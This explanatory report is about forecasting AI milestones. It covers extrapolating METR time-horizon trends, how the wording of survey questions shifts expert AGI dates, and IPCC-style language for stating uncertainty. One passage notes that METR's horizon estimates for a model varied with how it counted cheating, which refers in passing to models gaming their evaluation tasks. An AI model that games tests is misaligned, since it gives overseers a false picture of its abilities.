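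The speed of improvement in useful work is much harder to predict from test scores. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases grew a sixth as much as commits, but that ratio could change because it depends on how much of the process still needs people. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If companies come to trust such reviews, releases could rise quickly even if models' coding scores barely change. Without that trust, scores could keep rising with little effect on the software that reaches users.

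## Turning a trend into a date

People usually estimate when AI will reach a milestone by extending the trend in test results until it gets there. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the uncertainty comes from the starting value, the pace, the milestone, and the assumption that the pace will hold.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do a month's work.

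1. She chooses a measure, here METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.
2. She plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release dates of the record-setting models and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.
3. She chooses a threshold. A working year of 2,000 hours makes a working month about 167 hours.
4. She solves for the date:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / starting value)

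METR (2026) gives a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 doublings. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times: 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196 days for the whole record since 2019. At those rates, the 3.8 doublings would take 337, 497 or 747 days, calculated from METR's unrounded figures.

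The starting value is uncertain too, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Each wait in the table starts at the model's release.

| Starting value | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 448 days (April 2027) | 662 days (November 2027) | 995 days (October 2028) |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 337 days (January 2027) | 497 days (June 2027) | 747 days (February 2028) |
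| 66 hours | 1.3 | 119 days (June 2026) | 175 days (July 2026) | 263 days (October 2026) |

AI improves in all nine versions, but the dates differ by up to 28 months. The extreme dates are less likely than the middle ones. The two inputs also aren't independent, because if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 66 hours, recent growth must have been faster than METR estimated.

The three dates in the bottom row have already passed, but it is hard to tell whether they were right. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. AI had passed the working month by June under the most generous count, but GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't matched Opus 4.6 under the strictest.

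### Which pace to extend

Choosing between doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days means deciding how much of the past is relevant. A long record gives more data, but it includes GPT-2, which was built very differently from current models. A short record is more relevant but depends on a handful of releases. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the one since 2024.

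All three figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, which changed recent models' horizons more than earlier ones. The correction probably has little effect on the pace. At one doubling every 89 days, horizons double about 8.2 times in two years. Lowering the last value by 20%, the correction's largest reduction, removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 92 days.

A more recent figure for the doubling time is four months. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review in November 2026, attributes it to METR's original chart, but METR's first estimate, in 2025, was about seven months. Four months is closer to METR's later estimate of 131 days. At that rate, a time horizon that started at 12 hours would reach a working month in May 2027. According to the same account, METR found in its November tests that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

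METR chose a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which represents exponential growth, because it fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. It rejected a logistic curve, which starts out looking exponential and later levels off, because there was no sign of slowing. METR also points out that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

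An accelerating curve is just as hard to rule out. If the first doubling took 131 days and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the wait for a time horizon of one working month would fall from 497 days to about 431. But the same curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 1,310 days, so it couldn't be extended for long even if the acceleration were real.

Some evidence points to a recent acceleration at one company, Anthropic. METR's November report estimates a twofold speed-up there relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If horizons everywhere grew twice as fast, every wait in the table would halve. METR cautions that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that unusually slow growth from 2023 to 2025 may exaggerate the speed-up.

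The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding unreleased models. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

### What the interval leaves out

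METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time would put the working month between March and October 2027. The full range of plausible dates may be wider. One of the time-horizon method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

The interval may not account for changes in the test. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4, so the doubling time calculated from these two models alone is 188 days on the old tasks and 148 on the new ones.

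Analysts can check for this by linking the two versions, using models that have taken both:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new tasks multiply every horizon by the same factor, which may move the date but doesn't change the doubling time. Costa estimated β at 1.206 from seven models, so one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 on the new ones. That would shorten METR's old doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 137, close to the 131 that METR reported. Most of the apparent speedup therefore seems to have come from the new tasks.

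Seven models are too few to establish the size of the effect. The 95% interval for β runs from 1.02 to 1.39, or from almost no effect to a doubling time 28% shorter. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models. METR's interval allows for a different selection of similar tasks, and the new doubling time fell just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and an interval based on the old tasks can't account for that difference.

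Linking scores from two versions of an exam is harder when the versions differ more. Costa compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a later version with different questions and answer options, using six models with scores on both. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31 in percentage points, which suggests that the new exam spreads models further apart, but 0.98 in log odds, which suggests almost no difference in spread.

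Changing the harness, the software that runs the tests, can also change results. METR replaced its harness when it added tasks. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new harness, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. Taken at face value, the measured growth between the two models went from 3.7 doublings to 4.8. Much of this is probably noise, because three models tested on the enlarged collection got nearly the same horizons with either harness. METR could check this because it ran both, but a forecaster who combines scores from different organisations usually can't.

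### What counts as reaching the milestone

The required success rate can move the date more than any of these changes. METR's March analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. Completing month-long tasks 80% of the time therefore requires 7.2 doublings instead of 3.8. If both horizons double every 131 days, the extra doublings add 440 days.

A measured horizon of a month (167 hours) would also be hard to interpret. The collection METR used in January had no task longer than 30 hours, and of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. A month-long horizon would have come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the longest task.

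Among longer tasks, difficulty may also barely rise with length over some ranges and rise steeply over others, as Nguyen and Fithian found among shorter tasks. The doubling time would then change when models reached those ranges, even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

METR's choice of tasks affects its estimates even for horizons below 30 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for most of the difference. METR suspects that a few tasks that suited the model raised the estimate. Starting from the lower figure would delay the projected date of a one-working-month horizon by 65 to 145 days, depending on the doubling time.

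### Why the pace might change

A trend over time doesn't show why models improve. If much of the improvement comes from companies using more computing power each year, progress should slow when they can't keep adding more. To estimate how much it would slow, analysts need to know how capability depends on computing power.

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones this way and concluded that the public data couldn't support such a forecast without strong assumptions. Of the 62 systems he collected up to August 2026, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon. Companies with closed models had mostly not disclosed the computing power, and METR had not measured horizons for any of the 35 models whose weights are public.

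Most of the quantitative results (73.2%) also came from one source, METR's time-horizon tests. Costa calculates that the record is more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half of it. His audit is a single-author preprint on systems he selected for his own analysis, so these percentages don't describe all the evidence on AI progress. Companies hold some of the missing data and may be able to forecast better than outsiders.

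Ho and colleagues roughly estimate from their index that, with no increase in training compute, better methods alone would raise the best models' capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when compute grows too. By their conversion to time horizons, the doubling time would lengthen from about 4 months to 7.5, and the wait for a time horizon of one working month would lengthen from about 16 months to 29. Their range for the effect of better methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which corresponds to doubling times from nearly two years down to four and a half months.

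### How short-term forecasts have fared

One way to judge extrapolation is to look at how earlier forecasts turned out. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
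|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
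| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The second figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3, a much stronger OpenAI model.

The forecasters got the direction right every time, though on most of these measures hardly anyone would have predicted a fall. They overestimated some rates of change and underestimated others. Cybench scores, for example, rose by 47 points instead of the predicted 27. If the rise was steady, the best model passed the forecast for December in about July. Five months may not matter much, but if someone underestimates the pace by the same ratio in a longer forecast, a milestone expected in ten years arrives in less than six.

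Some forecast errors came from the measures. Respondents saw a revenue figure from August 2024, but by December the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Epoch doubts that the outdated figure explains the whole miss, because even tripling the later one gives only $19.2 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents forecast a score of 88%, but a model that solved every problem outside the defective set OpenAI later identified would score 83.6%, so they may have overestimated the quality of the test more than the progress of AI.

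Forecasters may predict a test score accurately and still misjudge what models can do. The FrontierMath prediction was off by less than a point, but models' scores rose when Epoch later corrected the test, so the predicted score was too low to reflect the models' ability.

The survey's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. A single event can't show that 30% was too low, since events with that probability should happen three times in ten. But Epoch notes an earlier study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with such work.

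### Where extrapolation fell short

Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the trend in their index from September 2024, using only earlier data. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's models. They think this was because of reasoning models, which set every new record after that point. They chose the date to make the test as hard as possible, so the small miss is encouraging. But a forecaster who used only the earlier trend could not have predicted the change.

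Uncertainty grows quickly when they extrapolate forward. They project a capability of 4.4 units by October 2028, which they convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks). The 17-week figure is hard to reproduce, because their published formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, which is 48 forty-hour weeks or 11 weeks of continuous time. The formula is exponential, so a difference of only 0.19 units on the index doubles the horizon.

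A METR employee had a similar experience with time horizons early in 2026. Software horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the employee wrote that forecasts made a month before already felt much too conservative. By May, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which was growth in the direction the long-run trend implied, but many months earlier.

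Scenario forecasts are harder to grade because they make many claims at once. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a surge in capabilities after AI automates AI research. Commenting on METR's Anthropic report, thezvi puts the estimated twofold speed-up several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can complete, and that the gap is widening. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied.

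Both could be right, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones. They disagree about how fast AI is improving and what to measure. The scenario's central events are set in 2027, so nobody can check its most important dates yet.

Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecasts that have come due mostly concern benchmark scores and revenue a year or so ahead, and may be little help in judging who is right on longer timescales. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch suggests one reason is that some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast, but consider those scores weaker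 evidence of how close AI is to doing everything people can.

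## How expert forecasts change with the wording of the question

Experts often forecast different dates when researchers change the wording of a question, and these differences can be larger than the changes of opinion that make headlines. Researchers can test for this inconsistency now, even though they can't yet check a forecast for the 2040s against events.

### Tasks or occupations

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778. Each respondent got only some of the questions.

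In 2023, 1,714 people forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecasts were for the full automation of labour, when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

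Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job. But the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and only in 2116 for all occupations. The other surveys had similar gaps:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
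| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

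Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is so large. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to.

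That last mistake is easy to make. In their RAND review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although the survey's instructions excluded deployment. They also confuse the question about tasks with an older, weaker definition, under which machines only have to match a typical person in most professions. Researchers checked the review's largely machine-written text. If they missed these errors, some survey respondents probably misread the questions too.

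The wording even affected whether forecasts seemed to be moving earlier or later. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, people who gave years estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2040. The answers from people who gave probabilities implied the same chance by 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

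That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The wording didn't cause the shift, because both surveys used both forms. Even the form that produced longer forecasts gave 34 years, less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to the rest.

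The 2047 forecast comes from an average, though people often call it the median expert's forecast. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of success by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 2%. The median respondent gives 2040 as the date with a 50% chance, but the average probability for that year is 44%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later.

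The margin of error around the combined curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, although the individual forecasts hadn't converged. It narrowed only because more people took part, which makes the average opinion easier to estimate.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes merging the answers about tasks and occupations into a single estimate, arguing that two separate results make the survey hard to summarise. Merging is reasonable if the two questions mean the same thing to respondents. If they don't, the merged date isn't a forecast for either one, and it hides the difference between the two sets of answers, which is one of the survey's most informative results. The paper also shows the range covered by the middle half of individual forecasts, which is a clear improvement on publishing only the average.

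### Comparing dates for AGI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of a regular survey of the same name, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). These rounds drew on 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. FRI puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI had arrived.

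Asking forecasters to assume that AGI will arrive before 2100 makes their median date earlier. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050. The date by which they give it a 50% chance overall must therefore be later. Combining the panel's medians in this way is only a rough guide to its opinion, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

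Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about general AI with different criteria. In July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Only the later milestone requires skill in robotics. The questions had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so the four-year difference is probably due more to the criteria than to who took part.

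| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

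Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site needs checkable criteria, which narrow the target and so make it easier to reach. That helps explain why the Metaculus dates are the earliest. But definitions can't explain the whole order of the dates, because the AI Impacts question about tasks includes physical work, which FRI's definition mostly leaves out, yet its date is eight years earlier. The kind of expert surveyed and the way each organisation combined the answers probably matter too.

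### The dispute over three scenarios

FRI also asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate one falls between them.

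Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as "best matching" the general level of progress. The average prediction was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. FRI originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slow scenario already describes a lot of progress and that the panel had no option for less, which could lead people to treat substantial progress as the minimum. Bouchard also objected that the institute left out the words "best matching" when it reported the results. A scenario can be the best match of three without coming true, so the chance that it matches best is higher than the chance that it happens.

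Bouchard later added that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose Dana is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while Omar thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote of 23%, but Dana sees no chance that the rapid scenario will get the most votes, and Omar sees a 23% chance.

Connacher Murphy of FRI replied that "best matching" covers progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that the panel could understand this. He agreed to restore the phrase. He defended the three scenarios as a compromise, since a longer list would be more complete but would tire respondents. He also noted that most of the survey used more concrete questions. He defended reporting the answers as probabilities too. He said no instrument can measure "the general level of AI progress",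 so FRI relies on the panel's future judgement, which also lets FRI reward accurate predictions.

In December 2025, FRI changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard was right about this, because the original wording described something the panel hadn't forecast. It is harder to say whether the scenarios biased the answers. To find out, FRI would have to give some panellists a different set of scenarios, including one with little or no progress.

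Bouchard's best evidence that wording can matter a great deal comes from FRI's own 2023 survey on existential risk. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Murphy replied that this gap arises because very low probabilities are especially difficult to elicit. That is a fair reason not to expect as large an effect in the scenario question, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

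### Disagreement about words and about the world

Two experts can give different dates for AGI without disagreeing about what will happen. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because a company may build AGI long before employers reorganise work around it.

Asking experts the same well-defined question is one way to identify disagreements about the world. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. "Substantially help" leaves some room for interpretation, but probably not enough to explain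 such a wide gap.

The experts also disagreed about medicines. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose half of a panel centres its forecasts on 2040 and half on 2060, and every forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two centres are each 10 years from the overall average of 2050, so the variance between experts is also 100, and each source accounts for half the total variance. The experts' actual forecasts split almost as evenly, with 51% of the variation between experts and 49% within individual forecasts. A reader who sees only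 one expert's range will therefore underestimate how widely expert opinion varies.

Some disagreements are about the present. Murphy reported that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, which another commenter found hard to believe. They may have disagreed about what AI could do, or about whether "can do" means doing a task once or doing it reliably. FRI had told the panel that "can do" meant doing a task about as reliably as a professional, but people may still have read the examples differently.

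Experts can also disagree about AI's effects even when they agree on how fast it will improve. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, rather than about the pace of progress. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not resolve that disagreement.

### Doubts about current methods

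One of the main factual disagreements is whether companies can reach AGI by giving today's kinds of model more computing power and data. In a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *What are AI researchers worried about?* alongside their own survey, which collected 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers in June and July 2024.

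In that larger survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The results are compatible with the AAAI survey, since someone can consider AGI inevitable and still expect it to need new methods. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately offered no definition of AGI and warn that the answers depend on how each person understood the term. "Inevitable" also doesn't imply a date, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2130 could both agree with the statement.

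O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future. They say this approach reveals little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. The criticism applies better to news reports that quote only the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance, because AI Impacts asked each person for three points on a probability curve and published examples of how widely the curves varied. But a researcher who thinks the question makes no sense can't express that by giving a date.

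A more recent poll shows that researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. But 52.4% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

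In the poll, 66% of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought it still needed a breakthrough. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, while any who said AGI already exists may have understood the two questions differently. The poll is too small to represent the field, but it shows that respondents can disagree about whether AGI has arrived even when they are given a definition.

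### What experts agree on

Experts agree most about the direction of progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecasts gave 33 of 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment website, at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Experts agree less about the speed of progress. Most respondents said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, while superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

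Findings also differ somewhat on whether an expert's workplace matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between their groups of experts. The interviews were few, but they concerned an extreme outcome on which the groups may differ more, and FRI's industry group wasn't limited to the leading AI companies.

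| Claim | What most experts agree on | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | AI will become able to do many more tasks | Whether current methods can lead to AGI, and whether AGI is inevitable |
| Rate | Progress has sped up in their own areas (60% said so in 2023, and 17% said it had slowed) | Whether AI research by AI will cause a much larger acceleration |
| Date | Human-level AI will probably come sooner than experts thought in 2022 | Which decade it will come in, even when everyone answers the same question |

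How much this agreement is worth depends on where the experts got their opinions. If they have all read the same few charts, an error in those charts affects all of them. Statisticians can express this as the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as a group of n experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors, assuming all the experts are equally accurate. A thousand experts provide as much information as a thousand independent opinions if ρ is 0, but only about as much as five if ρ is 0.2. Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts about the 2040s until those forecasts can be checked, but it is unlikely to be close to zero because so much of the evidence comes from METR and Epoch AI.

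Giving forecasters the same starting figure can lead them to similar but inaccurate forecasts, as FRI's spring survey shows. FRI told forecasters that METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours and asked how long it would be by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon of about 4 hours was already longer than all three medians.

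Sarma and colleagues find that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models based on computing power, and under several definitions of AGI. On Metaculus, for example, the expected date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They argue that this consistency strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent. The methods differ, but the people using them saw the same products and read many of the same results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be.

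Experts who rely on the same evidence can still have good reason to agree that AI is improving. Anyone can check that claim against tests from many organisations, and researchers also see progress in their own work. Agreement on a date would be much weaker evidence for that date, because most of the reasons for choosing one decade over another come from extending the same trends.

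## How to state forecasts to the public

Experts who agree that AI is improving but disagree about when it will match people often use much the same words for both claims. Someone who reads that AI "will soon" do something can't tell whether the claim rests on strong evidence or a guess. Climate scientists had a similar problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted special terms for uncertainty, but its working groups used them inconsistently, so in 2010 it issued common guidance.

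### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes likelihood, the probability of an outcome, from confidence in a finding, which depends on the evidence behind it.

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and thousands of past tosses support that figure. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that AI will do all office work by 2045 may have only a few rough, conflicting arguments. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but confidence in the second figure is much lower. One good study might move the AI forecast to 30% or 70%, while another toss would not change the estimate for the coin.

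The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how much the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). It uses five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The IPCC doesn't calculate these levels with a formula, and medium confidence doesn't mean a probability of 50%. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. Many published results about AI trace back to METR's tests, so they aren't fully independent.

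Likelihood has its own scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, since the phrase means a probability between a third and two-thirds.

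Mastrandrea and colleagues also match the form of a statement to what the authors know. Four of their six cases apply readily to AI:

- If a quantity is ambiguous or can't be measured, authors describe the evidence and the agreement but give no level of confidence. Anyone who doubts that a single scale can measure "general capability" would put it here.
- If authors know the direction of a change but not its size, they give their confidence in the direction and explain why they don't expect the opposite.
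- If they can give a range, they attach a probability to it where possible and explain what sets its limits.
- If they can give a probability for an event, they may state it without a level of confidence, but only when their confidence is high or very high.

Under the last rule, an author could report that a survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, but couldn't adopt that as a finding without much better evidence. If applied rigidly, the rule would leave many of the questions governments most want answered without probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly allow for this by asking for information on unlikely but severe outcomes, in words if numbers aren't possible.

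They also suggest assessing the two halves of a conditional finding separately. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will grow from 12 hours to one month in about 16 months. We can be very confident in the arithmetic but much less confident that the doubling will continue. A headline that leaves out the "if" makes the forecast sound as certain as the arithmetic.

### How people read uncertain statements

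These scales help only if readers understand them as intended. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities they conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when people could consult the definitions.

Budescu and colleagues published a larger study in 2014, with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People again gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be and "very unlikely" as more likely. When the sentence itself included the numerical range beside the term, their answers moved closer to the official meanings, and they distinguished better between the terms. The same pattern appeared across the samples and languages. Printing the range each time a term appears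 therefore works much better than only defining the terms in a table at the front of a report.

Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may also interpret a term differently depending on the stakes. "Unlikely" could suggest one probability for a human catastrophe and another for a missed sales target. Framing matters too, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. The researchers suggest giving both probabilities. A forecaster could write that there is a 20% chance that AI progress will triple in speed and an 80% chance that it won't.

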